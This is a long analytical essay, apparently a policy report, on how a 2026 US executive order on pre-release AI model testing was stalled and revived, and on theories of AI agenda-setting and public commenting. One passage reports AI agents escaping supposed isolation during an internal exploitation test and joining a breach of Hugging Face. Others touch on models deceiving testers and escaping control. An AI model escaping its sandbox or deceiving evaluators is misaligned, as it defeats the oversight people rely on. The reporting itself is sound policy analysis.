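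Four people told Politico that the signing was delayed partly because chief executives could not come at short notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were expected to send someone more junior. CNN reported that the White House had already postponed the signing several times. Most likely Trump had never been keen on the order, and Sacks gave him reasons to act on his doubts when the ceremony was already looking less impressive.

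### How the order came back

The senior official told Politico, "This isn't canceled, it's postponed," and was right. Wiles and Bessent had been caught off guard and were unhappy, and Bessent worried that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banking system. They worked with Cairncross to revive the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI firms helped by telling the administration that it could not put off an order forever because their models would only become more powerful.

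Officials worked through the weekend and held a high-level meeting on Monday, 1 June, which Sacks joined by phone. Trump concluded that enough of the industry would accept a 30-day window and gave his approval that night. Aides wrote the final language on Tuesday morning, and Trump signed it the same day, this time in private.

The companies' acceptance of 30 days does not fit the second invented example, in which an official whose ideal is 14 days prefers no review to a 30-day one. The companies may have asked for 14 days as an opening bid. They may also have cared little about the difference, since both texts set only a maximum ("up to"). Or they may have come to believe that without this order they would face a worse one later, which is roughly what the executives implied in their argument to the White House.

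### What changed between the two texts

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the full May draft, which is nearly identical to the signed order the White House published. The title, opening statement of purpose, deadlines and instructions on prosecuting criminals match almost word for word. A few of the changes only tidy the language, such as "Federal Government" in place of "U.S. Government".

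*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences between the draft and the order. The order cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30. It also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult, whereas the draft had listed the director of NIST, who reports to the secretary, but not the secretary. The second change looks like an edit a department would request during clearance, though nobody has said publicly who requested it.

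In both texts, the window is the time before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", a selected group that also gets early access. News reports usually describe it, misleadingly, as the time before the model's public release. Neither text limits how long the partners may have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

The order's clause rejecting mandatory licensing appeared word for word in the May draft, although the law firm Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) presents it as evidence of a lighter touch than earlier drafts. Bessent made the opposite error on 3 June, when he told a senator that the order was not scaled back from earlier drafts, as FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports. Little had been scaled back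 except the number that people had been fighting over.

People drew opposite conclusions about who had won. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the order a minor win for the tech industry and thought Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war". *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, "still rule the roost".

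Both readings are defensible because they judge the order against different goals. The companies wanted the 90 days cut to 14 and got 30. Anyone who wanted no order at all got very little. The new text also did almost nothing about Sacks's larger objections. It added no exemption for small updates and no protection against a later administration. On the day of the signing, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was still complaining about the "fiction of 'voluntarism'", in remarks that Lennett quotes. Sacks praised the signed order for expressly forbidding a new licensing regime, according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) on the conservative site NewsBusters, although the draft he helped to stop had forbidden one too.

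### A framework that few people have seen

The signed order gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers". Common Dreams' *Progressive Caucus Leader Says Trump 'Too Busy Cashing In' to Regulate AI* reports that several industry sources told a CNN reporter on Friday, 31 July, that they had not seen draft details. The following Monday, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry partners would come in the next day to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

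Some developers may have worked on the framework earlier, and the CNN reporter's sources may not have been the people in their companies who would know. But a meeting held after the text was final gave developers little chance to help design it. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News checked on 10 September.

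The order required a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, which gives the government a reason to keep part of the work secret, but it did not require the framework itself to be classified. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by early September a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling for the framework to be published. It also notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers, whose models anyone can download and modify. A large developer that has read the terms can plan a release around them, which gives it an advantage over a small developer that has not.

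Secrecy also makes it hard to judge how much the agencies agreed on the framework. They met their deadline, so none of them held it up for long. They may have agreed on every detail, or they may have left the awkward questions vague and postponed the argument until the first company submits a model. Publishing the framework would expose any such gaps, which could be one reason the White House has avoided doing so, though officials have not said this.

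### The self-regulator that stalled

Bessent's next proposal made less progress. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, member-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Several people suggested a similar body for AI. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, says that he proposed one in April and that Google adopted the structure in June. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed his own version in July.

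The administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet AI models with the industry's help, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which the regulator would have reported to the SEC. Trump had not yet reviewed the plan, according to ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Considers Creating FINRA-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

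Early reactions were favorable. Sam Altman of OpenAI called Hassabis's proposal "thoughtful", and Musk called it a good starting point for discussion. Fortune (2026) reported that even Sacks said the proposal had merit and was better than direct government regulation. The administration then circulated a draft executive order internally, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

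In September the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had spoken to Trump about their concerns with a plan for an industry-funded regulator and had stalled it. This was very probably the same plan. Musk's part in stalling it need not contradict his praise in July, because calling a proposal "a good starting point" doesn't commit anyone to the draft that follows. People can agree on the idea of a self-regulator and still disagree about who pays for it, who sits on its board and whether it can delay a release.

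On 29 September Trump and a group of executives signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal and external reviews of AI. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord is much weaker than a standing regulator on FINRA's model. It also avoided most of the questions that could have divided those present, who included Huang and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, an advocate of slowing development.

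The June order had survived a similar intervention. Its supporters could bring Trump a scaled-back version of the same text, with one number changed, and several large companies supported it. A new regulator is harder to scale back. According to Hindustan Times, Wiles, Bessent and others had met almost daily since the May dispute to discuss possible safeguards, so a lack of effort probably does not explain the difference.

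### Was Sacks a veto player?

Sacks was co-chair of a White House advisory council on technology when he called Trump, and he had no legal power to veto an executive order. The best evidence that he had no veto in practice either is that Trump signed almost the same text twelve days later.

Sacks may nevertheless have had something close to a veto. The White House had treated him as someone whose agreement it needed. Three senior officials briefed him before the signing, and he took part in the meeting that revived the order. By the time Trump signed, the window was shorter, as Sacks had asked, and Sacks praised the result in public. No published account describes Trump signing the order while Sacks was still trying to stop it, so the order may have gone through because he had dropped his opposition.

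A clearer test would be a measure that Sacks opposed to the end and Trump approved anyway. Without such a case, the safest conclusion is that Sacks could delay an order and get it changed as long as Trump was willing to listen. Trump is therefore the only certain veto player. Unlike a senator, who has a vote regardless, Sacks could suddenly lose his power if Trump stopped listening to him.

It is harder to say whether he was an adviser or an outside advocate. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, calls him the "former" czar and describes his actions as lobbying. The Wall Street Journal calls him a White House adviser. Unlike an ordinary advocate, he had a government role, official briefings and a staff. But he was also passing on the industry's complaints, and his venture firm held stakes in many AI start-ups even after ethics officials made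 it sell some of its holdings. Some administration officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation.

He was an adviser, but on 21 May he acted as an advocate. His position helps to explain why he was so effective. An outside lobbyist would have had to persuade someone to take the message to Trump, and the officials who had negotiated the order might then have heard of it in time to reply.

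Making the order voluntary removed the need for a new statute, but it gave the companies a sort of veto of their own. Each large developer could decide whether the order would apply to its models, and the framework would do nothing if developers refused to use it. Trump therefore had a practical reason, beyond any deference to powerful friends, to care whether enough of the industry would accept 30 days.

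### Should a president override a cleared text?

The agencies' authority over an executive order comes from the president, and voters can hold him responsible for it in a way that they cannot hold a deputy assistant secretary. If his officials agree on something he does not want, their agreement is a weak reason for him to sign it. Clearance also tends to hide doubts, because an adviser who "can live with" a text may have serious objections but no good opportunity to press them.

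The objection to 90 days also had some merit. *AI Governance by Phone Call*, by two law professors (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026), cites a point by Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, that companies had recently released six models within three months. If developers submitted models at that rate and the government kept each for the full 90 days, testers would have about six to review at any time. With a 30-day limit they would have about two, a considerable difference for an office as small as CAISI. The cancellation delayed the order by twelve days and arguably made it more workable.

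Frazier and Rozenshtein criticize how the decision was made. They accept that a 90-day window has real drawbacks, and that letting officials help choose the "trusted partners" allows them to pick winners. But they think that without a reliable way to work through such disagreements, government policy will depend on whom the president spoke to last. They argue that without an order, officials would still get access to models through back channels, on terms set case by case, and a serious attack would then lead to hurried and excessive rules. Frazier and Dean Ball, the Action Plan's main author, had earlier called for a similar testing period, so Frazier had a stake in the draft. Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote on 26 May, a week before Trump signed.

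His signature weakens their case about this order, but another part of it is sound. If one call can undo months of negotiation, companies and officials have less reason to make concessions while the text is circulating. They do better to say little, save their strongest objection for the last day and take it straight to the president. The other participants then cannot answer, as the officials who disagreed with Sacks about small updates presumably could not on that Thursday morning. The stalled regulator suggests that some executives had learned this by September.

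Nobody seriously disputes that Trump was entitled to refuse to sign. But in May he seems to have heard a new objection without hearing the reply, which weakened the decision. The 1 June meeting came closer to a fair hearing, since Wiles and Bessent attended, Sacks joined by phone, and the decision came afterwards. A White House could hold such a meeting whenever someone wants to stop a text that the agencies have cleared, though only the president could make himself follow that practice.

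## How AI safety gets onto the government's agenda

When David Sacks called Trump in May 2026 to stop the order on frontier models, the White House had already decided that testing these models before release warranted a presidential order. That decision would have seemed unlikely in January. Trump had sought to minimize regulation of AI, including by the states, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). In 2025, his administration had also removed "safety" from the name of its testing institute.

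Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems and solutions get officials' serious attention while others do not. People use the term for three distinct activities. Raising a problem means persuading officials that a condition they have been living with needs action. Framing a problem means describing it in a way that determines what kind of problem it is and therefore whose job it is. Supplying a solution means having one ready when officials ask what to do. A researcher may get a senator to worry about AI, but the senator may see it as a contest with China and turn to export controls.

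### Streams and windows

The American political scientist John Kingdon published the best-known account of agenda-setting in 1984. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, traces it to a 1972 paper that compared organisations to garbage cans in which problems, solutions and people looking for work mix more or less at random.

Kingdon divides the agenda-setting process into three streams. The problem stream contains conditions that officials have come to believe they should fix. The policy stream contains proposals that analysts, academics and officials have been refining, often for years. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood, interest groups and changes of personnel. The streams mostly run independently. In Kingdon's terms, a policy window is a period when they come together, and policy entrepreneurs are the people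 who use it to push a measure through.

In Kingdon's account, a solution can come before officials want it, whereas in textbooks an official notices a problem, considers the options and picks one. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that people may need to produce solutions early because attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch. They add that many policy windows open, but most close before anyone can use them.

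An alarming event alone does not open a policy window. According to Signé's summary, Thomas Birkland found in 1998 that such an event's effect depends on whether the public already cares about the subject, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to act. Later scholars divided the window into an agenda window, when a problem is matched with a solution and somebody makes a proposal, and a decision window, when the proposal has to get past vetoes and win enough votes.

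The weakness of Kingdon's approach is that almost any success looks, in hindsight, like three streams meeting. Cairney (2017) complains in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that most scholars apply the approach superficially, without connecting its concepts to their results. The approach does rule some things out, though. If officials regularly invented new measures from scratch after each scare, Kingdon would be wrong that solutions come first.

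### Coalitions of believers

Paul Sabatier, another American political scientist, developed a rival account in the late 1980s. He thought the people who work on an issue, including legislators, officials, researchers, lobbyists and journalists, sort themselves into a few advocacy coalitions, each held together by shared beliefs. Their deepest beliefs, such as how far the state should restrain markets, hardly ever change, and their beliefs about the policy area change slowly. Coalitions will give way on details, such as the length of a review period, to protect these more important beliefs.

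Sabatier thought one had to watch a policy area for at least a decade to understand it. Policy changes when an outside event shifts public support, money or offices from one coalition to another, when tired opponents strike a deal, or when people learn something. Weible (2008), writing in the same tradition, notes that expert information can change beliefs and policy over long periods.

Kingdon and Sabatier differ most about what a shock does. Kingdon argues that it gives an opportunity to whoever has a solution ready, because many officials are still undecided. Sabatier argues that most participants took sides long ago, and that each coalition will cite the shock as proof that it was right.

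Kingdon left it unclear who acts in each of his streams. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) combine his theory with the theory of advocacy coalitions, placing those coalitions in the politics stream, communities of experts in the problem stream, and groups attached to a favourite policy tool in the policy stream. American AI policy is rather young for a theory about change over decades, and its coalitions may still be forming. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff observe that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan, and look for the triggers that made it partisan.

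### Mythos and the banks

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos and declined to release it to the public. According to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, the company had found in its own tests that the model could discover hidden software flaws faster and on a larger scale than any existing tool or human effort. Anthropic gave access only to a vetted group of companies that would use it for defence.

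On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered the heads of large banks at the Treasury and warned them about the risk. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) relied on unnamed sources, but Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. The meeting may have been a little less dramatic than the headlines suggested, since many of the bankers were already in Washington for other business.

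Anthropic raised this problem. It had been discussing the model's abilities with the government before the announcement, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell considers the bank meeting "undoubtedly a reflection of those discussions". The warning was credible partly because Anthropic was holding back a model it could have sold, though describing a model as too dangerous to sell is also good publicity for the company that made it.

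The company did not need support throughout the government because it had the Treasury's attention. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company as a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over guardrails on classified systems, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, but the company still took part in the White House talks on the order.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already been submitting models voluntarily to the Commerce Department's testers for a few years, as iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* points out, so officials only had to formalize an existing practice. The order also had political support, because a Republican White House could ignore campaigners worried about AI much more easily than banks worried about being hacked. Bessent said in mid-May that the Treasury had consulted the banks while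 developing the order. He came closest to being the policy entrepreneur here, since he helped revive the order after Trump called off the signing. Trump signed it exactly eight weeks after the Mythos announcement.

Kingdon's account explains this timing well, but Sabatier's better explains how little the administration's general outlook changed. In the order's opening section, as published by the White House, the administration still takes credit for removing constraints on developers and says it will not stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Trump accepted a measure that AI safety advocates had long wanted, but not their reasons for it. In September, three months after signing the order, he dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

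In *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, the blogger thezvi concludes more broadly that the range of acceptable policy had shifted and doing nothing was no longer viable. This seems right about hacking but is less convincing about AI safety in general, given what Trump said in September.

### What the cybersecurity frame let in and left out

In its material on the order, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes the danger as models that find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and carry out complex cyber operations with little human input. A politician who regards runaway AI as science fiction can agree with all of that. The framing also suited the agencies, because the NSA and the Treasury already had responsibilities for cyber defence, and testers can measure hacking skill fairly directly by counting the flaws a model exploits.

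This framing left out much of what AI safety researchers worry about, including loss of control, in which a system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. The order's framework covers models because of their cyber abilities, so a model that habitually deceived its testers could fall outside it if it was mediocre at hacking. The ability to help make biological weapons does not bring a model into the framework either, whereas Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would have the NSA test for it.

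The order also leaves a gap in timing, because its 30-day period comes before a developer gives a model to outside partners, and the developer may have been using the model internally for months by then. A check shortly before release is sensible if the main danger is that a customer will misuse the model. But if the model itself might misbehave, it could do so on the company's own computers before any government tester had seen it.

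Tests of hacking skill are also somewhat useful for assessing the risk of losing control of an AI system. A system that escaped its developer would probably have to break into other computers, so a model that can't hack is less worrying for both misuse and loss of control. These tests can show what a model is able to do, but they are poor evidence of what it would do unprompted.

Some people who wanted government action disliked the order. thezvi reports that when it seemed unlikely to go ahead, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for warning about loss of control, agreed that its regime was likely worse than nothing. A reasonable argument for the order is that testers who get a model early to check its hacking skills could, with the developer's agreement, check other things too. But the focus on hacking also determined who leads the work, and nobody has told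 the NSA to look for deception.

### Stories against expert information

Mythos came with both technical evidence and a gripping story about a model too dangerous to release. We cannot tell from one case which of them got officials' attention. Two political scientists at Purdue University compared stories and technical evidence in an experiment on American state legislators, with much less at stake.

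For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly assigned each office one of six messages. Each message contained a narrative, expert information or, as the control, basic background on the think tank, and each type had one version stressing technological competition and another stressing ethics. The narratives included American rivalry with China and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. The expert messages offered neutral facts and a fact sheet.

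The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked through to the material, or registered for or attended a webinar in December 2021. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and narratives by 34 percent, but the researchers concluded only that narratives were as effective as expert information. The ethical frame did as well as the competitive one. Engagement was higher in well-staffed legislatures and in states with little experience of AI policy. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) points out that the legislatures with the least access to information may need it most, and they were harder to reach.

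These percentages are relative increases, so the effects may have been smaller in practice than they seem. If 5 percent of the control offices had engaged (an invented figure), expert information would have raised the rate to 6.4 percent and narratives to 6.7 percent. With about 2,400 offices in each group, the difference between narratives and expert information would be about seven offices.

Engagement with an email is also weak evidence of how a legislator would vote. An assistant may have clicked the link. A click takes a second and commits nobody to anything, and a legislator may read about a problem in order to argue that it is exaggerated. Opponents who would lobby against a real bill had no reason to reply to a webinar invitation.

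Political scientist Adam Zelizer ran an experiment that came closer to legislators' decisions, testing whether a briefing changed their positions on real bills. As he explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he worked for a caucus in a southern state legislature and briefed about 75 legislators on four bills each, drawn at random from 16. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on AI safety.

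The Schiffs also sent their emails a year before ChatGPT's release, and none of the emails focused on loss of control. A story about a system that might one day escape its developers could be less effective than one about a wrongful arrest, because it has no victim or culprit yet.

### How Congress talked about AI

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), Daniel Schiff studied whether members of Congress take their cues about AI from the public. He collected about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to detect three frames: innovation (economic growth), ethics (harms such as bias and threats to rights) and competition (China and national security).

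Almost none of Congress's tweets on AI used the ethics or competition frames at first, but over the three years ethics grew to about half of them and competition to about a quarter. When the public used any of the frames, it mostly talked about innovation, and ethics appeared in about 8 percent of its tweets by the end. Schiff then estimated, week by week, how many more tweets Congress posted when public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized swing.

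| Frame | Rise in Congress's tweets over the weekly average | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets about AI | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 3.7% | 0.733 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a link this strong. By the usual cutoff of 0.05, Congress followed the public on AI in general and on innovation, but Schiff could not show that it did on ethics or competition. The ethics result is too uncertain to rule out some influence.

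The increases are modest, since 22.4 percent was about one and a half extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress. Schiff warns that they don't prove one group influenced the other, because a news event could have prompted both to tweet. People who tweet with #AI are also unrepresentative of the public.

Members of Congress therefore seem to have picked up their interest in AI ethics from a source other than the public on Twitter, perhaps from campaign groups, academics or the press, but they did not necessarily do much about it. Schiff's study of federal policy documents, *Looking through a policy window*, found that advocates of AI ethics had remarkable success in getting attention, but that the government added their concerns to a traditional strategy built on economic and geopolitical goals. Similarly, a 2026 order included pre-release testing under a title that begins with "Promoting"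 and puts innovation ahead of security. Schiff's data are too early to include AI safety as a separate frame, which he says became more popular later.

### Does only a shock move policy?

AI safety policy has advanced without a disaster, although people who despair of Congress sometimes conclude that it can't. No accident preceded the binding chip export rule of January 2025, which an administration issued shortly before leaving office. The AI Action Plan followed a change of president. California enacted a law on frontier developers' safety practices in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill and asked a group of experts for advice. Sabatier would have seen this as opponents learning and accepting less than they wanted.

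A shock alone does not put AI safety on the government's agenda either, as the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 illustrates. OpenAI's agents broke into the platform from an internal test that, in the company's words, "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. The breach came much closer to loss of control than anything Mythos was known to have done by April.

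Within days, Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). It would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing power to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast.

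By September, senators of both parties were negotiating a bill of their own. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. The talks may have owed more to a researcher's resignation than to the breach. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) cites a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that the main reason for the talks was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned publicly about the risk of extinction.

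None of this had produced a binding federal measure by early December. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, Lau and colleagues report, and the accord that Trump and the chief executives signed that month was voluntary. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts a difficult fight for the incoming Democratic majorities, partly because Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

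Mythos prompted the drafting of an executive order without having damaged anything, while the Hugging Face breach was a real intrusion, so the severity of the shock can't explain the different outcomes. Birkland's conditions explain a little of the difference. Everyone understands what it would mean for hackers to get into a bank, but few voters had heard of Hugging Face, and a company could describe the breach as a test that went wrong. Organised groups were ready, as the open letters of 2026 showed.

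Public interest in AI and data centres was also high. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called them a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. That figure doesn't distinguish voters who were afraid of rogue AI agents from those who were angry about data centres' electricity use.

The two events differed most in what people asked for afterward. Officials responded to Mythos by seeking a voluntary framework, which needed one signature, while legislators responded to the breach by seeking powers to shut systems down, which needed both chambers of Congress and probably the president. Both events created an opening to get AI safety onto the agenda, but the only measures that got through were ones companies could decline.

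Five months is a short time to pass a statute, and the politics have since changed. House Democrats elected Lieu as chair of their caucus on 18 November, and he wants his bill passed before this Congress ends. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* reports that the Democrats' committee leaders have asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. It also suggests that AI provisions could pass as part of a defence or spending bill that the president can't easily veto.

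If Lieu's bill fails, he can reintroduce it in January so that it will already be before Congress when the next incident occurs. Ideally, the new version would cover breaches that begin inside a company's own tests.

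## Outside analysts and the evidence they supply

For a bill to be ready when the next incident occurs, someone has to write it in advance, and officials seldom have the time. Dean Ball told Statecraft that the White House chief of staff looks about ten days ahead, and that advisers who need information need it immediately. Officials also can't easily publish a half-formed idea online and revise it after strangers criticize it. Ball concluded that the White House is a poor place to develop ideas and that people have to arrive with theirs "fully baked". He had done most of the research behind the AI Action Plan before he joined.

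Analysts are outsiders who supply evidence or policy designs, often from think tanks, universities and research organisations. They write briefings, design policy measures and sometimes draft the text of those measures. Some evaluate AI systems, as METR did when it examined the agents behind the Hugging Face breach. Some funders also pay for specialists to work temporarily in government offices.

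Outside proposals can be very detailed. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wrote *The White House* with the legal group Governing for Impact during Biden's presidency. The paper proposes that agencies consider AI risks before they award grants. It cites the statutes that let OMB issue guidance on grants and lists the provisions OMB could amend, down to the subsection. Another of its proposals would protect federal contractors' employees from badly designed AI management tools. Courts had recently blocked two of Biden's rules for contractors, so the two groups explained why the same reasoning would not defeat this one. Government lawyers raise such questions during clearance, and a drafter who used the proposal would have had an answer.

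The two groups also did work that the agencies had neglected. In 2020 OMB told agencies to list the statutes that allowed them to regulate AI, but apart from the health department, they generally failed to comply.

Detailed designs can go out of date quickly. Much of this design built on Biden's AI order and the guidance that followed it, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The statutes remained, but the new officials had different aims and little reason to use them.

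### The comments on the Action Plan

In February 2025, OSTP asked the public to submit ideas for the Action Plan by 15 March, according to Just Security's *US AI Action Plan*. OSTP received 10,068 submissions. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy, used AI to extract the recommendations and put them in a searchable database.

About 93 percent of the submissions came from individuals, according to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). Around 95 percent of these concerned copyright, often its effect on artists, and more than 90 percent were very short, negative and without much substance. They were good evidence that many people were angry, which a politician might want to know, but they contained little that someone drafting policy could use.

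IFP expected to find most of the substantive ideas in 721 submissions from organisations. It counted 4,784 recommendations, of which 1,129 concerned infrastructure such as power and data centres, and 605 concerned gathering evidence of AI's risks, for example through standard tests and outside audits. Frontier developers tended to write about infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and to avoid the subject of risk evidence, although they presumably had more of that evidence than anyone else.

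Ball says many of the comments helped him and a few were extremely useful. He singles out specific, actionable proposals on power for data centres, which helped him learn a subject he needed to understand. Other comments, such as those from groups representing dairy farmers, gave him perspectives he would never have considered. He wanted to write a section on agriculture but left it out because he had too few proposals he felt sure about, and developing them would have taken time. New perspectives were therefore less useful to him than proposals he could adopt without much further research.

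Some organisations stayed involved after commenting. The Federation of American Scientists gathered ideas from scientists and engineers through its Day One Project and used them in its comments. It then assessed the finished plan in *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*.

*AI in every home*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares the comments with the plan. Most commenters wanted government and industry to collaborate, and the plan directed agencies to work with industry. The plan went further than commenters had suggested on speeding up permits for data centres and chip factories. These results are weak evidence of who persuaded whom, because Trump had already set American dominance in AI as the goal and many commenters wrote with that in mind.

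### Narrowing and widening the options

Roger Pielke, an American scholar of science policy, described several roles experts can play when a decision involves both uncertainty and conflicting values. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) uses three of them. An issue advocate supports a particular policy and offers evidence that narrows the choice. An honest broker widens the choice by offering evidence that represents diverse views. A science arbiter supplies the facts an official asks for.

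Suppose an official asks three experts about pre-release review. The issue advocate explains why the government should require a 90-day test. The honest broker describes voluntary tests, private audits, mandatory tests and no review at all, with the drawbacks of each. The science arbiter says how reliably existing tests detect hacking ability. The term "honest broker" doesn't imply that the advocate is less honest.

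IFP acts as both an honest broker and an issue advocate. Its database lets anyone find proposals from organisations that disagree with IFP, which is close to what Pielke meant by an honest broker. But IFP also takes positions. For example, it thinks selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China carries significant risk, and it has argued for building data centres on federal land. The *Statecraft* interviewer, who works for IFP, raised both subjects with Ball.

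IFP's choices affected even its work as a broker. The first version of the database highlighted 33 comments, according to the Open Source Initiative, which had co-written one of them. IFP later added all 10,068, but its written overview describes in detail only the popular topics that overlap with its own interests. Someone who read only the overview would see fewer options than someone who searched the database.

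Pielke's distinction therefore works better for individual pieces of work than for whole organisations. An official can use IFP's database to look for options and still treat its proposal on federal land as advocacy. The Center for American Progress is harder to place because it mixes the two roles in one document. It calls its proposals a "menu" for discussion, but every item is a way for the government to do more, and the Center also says that agencies "cannot and should not wait" to use their existing powers.

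Officials need analysts because they lack time, which probably also favours advocates. An adviser with two days to prepare a memo may prefer one finished proposal to a fair account of six. A broker can help by working out each option in as much detail as an advocate would, but this takes far more work.

### What people cite when they comment on AI rules

Tran and colleagues studied the evidence that people send to regulators, with an interest in regulatory capture, in which an industry sways policy towards its own interests and away from the public's. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called one form of it "information capture", in which well-resourced participants gain an advantage by submitting huge amounts of technical material. If this happened through public comments on AI, one would expect companies to cite more than everyone else.

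The researchers searched the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, for terms such as "frontier model". From 208 results they selected 40 dockets, the public files on proposed rules and requests for information, across 10 agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The search produced 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also removed duplicates, mass-campaign letters and files without readable text, which left 2,664 comments.

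Commenters cite sources through links, footnotes and reference lists, so the researchers wrote separate instructions for each style. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash extract each citation and the sentence it supported, and checked its output against documents they had marked up by hand. About 82 percent of the citing sentences the model extracted were correct, and it found about 90 percent of those marked by hand. These error rates are tolerable for comparing large groups, provided the model makes similar mistakes with each.

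Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers estimated how many each group would make in a comment of the same length. They also allowed for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented several times. The last column of the table is the business figure multiplied by each group's ratio.

| Commenter | Citations relative to business, at equal length | 95% confidence interval | Expected citations in a comment of typical length |
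|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.79 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | (baseline) | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33 to 2.08 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 1.29 to 3.59 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 1.83 to 2.95 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 1.74 to 3.32 | 9.6 |

Civil society organisations and universities cited more than twice as much as businesses did. The bottom four groups in the table did not differ significantly from one another. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. They add that companies have other routes, such as lobbying and testimony to Congress.

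Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses, but cited research at about the same rate. The researchers suspect that companies write informally and leave the legal argument to their trade associations. If so, the table understates how well documented the industry's case is.

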